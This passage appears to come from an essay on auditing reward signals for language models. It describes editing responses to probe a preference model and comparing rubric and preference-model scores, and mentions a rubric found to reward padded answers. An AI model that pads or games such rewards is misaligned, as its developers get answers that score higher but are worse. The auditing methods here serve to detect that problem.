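An auditor can also edit a response and see how its score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with a rubric reward, but the method needs only scores, so it works equally well with a preference model. To test for coherence, for example, the auditor could shuffle the sentences of note B, which would not change its rubric score. If a preference model's score fell sharply, the model would be responding to the order of the sentences, even if nobody could say exactly what makes the original order better. But an edit only tests for what the auditor thought of changing, so this method can also miss an unexpected preference.

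Comparing the two kinds of reward requires less guessing in advance. A developer could score the same responses with a rubric and a preference model, then read the pairs on which they disagree most. Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar method, comparing judgments made with and without the rubric, to find that it was rewarding padded answers. If the rubric put note A first and the preference model put note B first, the developer would have a reason to look closely at two notes that might otherwise get no attention. Somebody would still have to decide which reward was wrong, because the preference model might simply favour longer notes.
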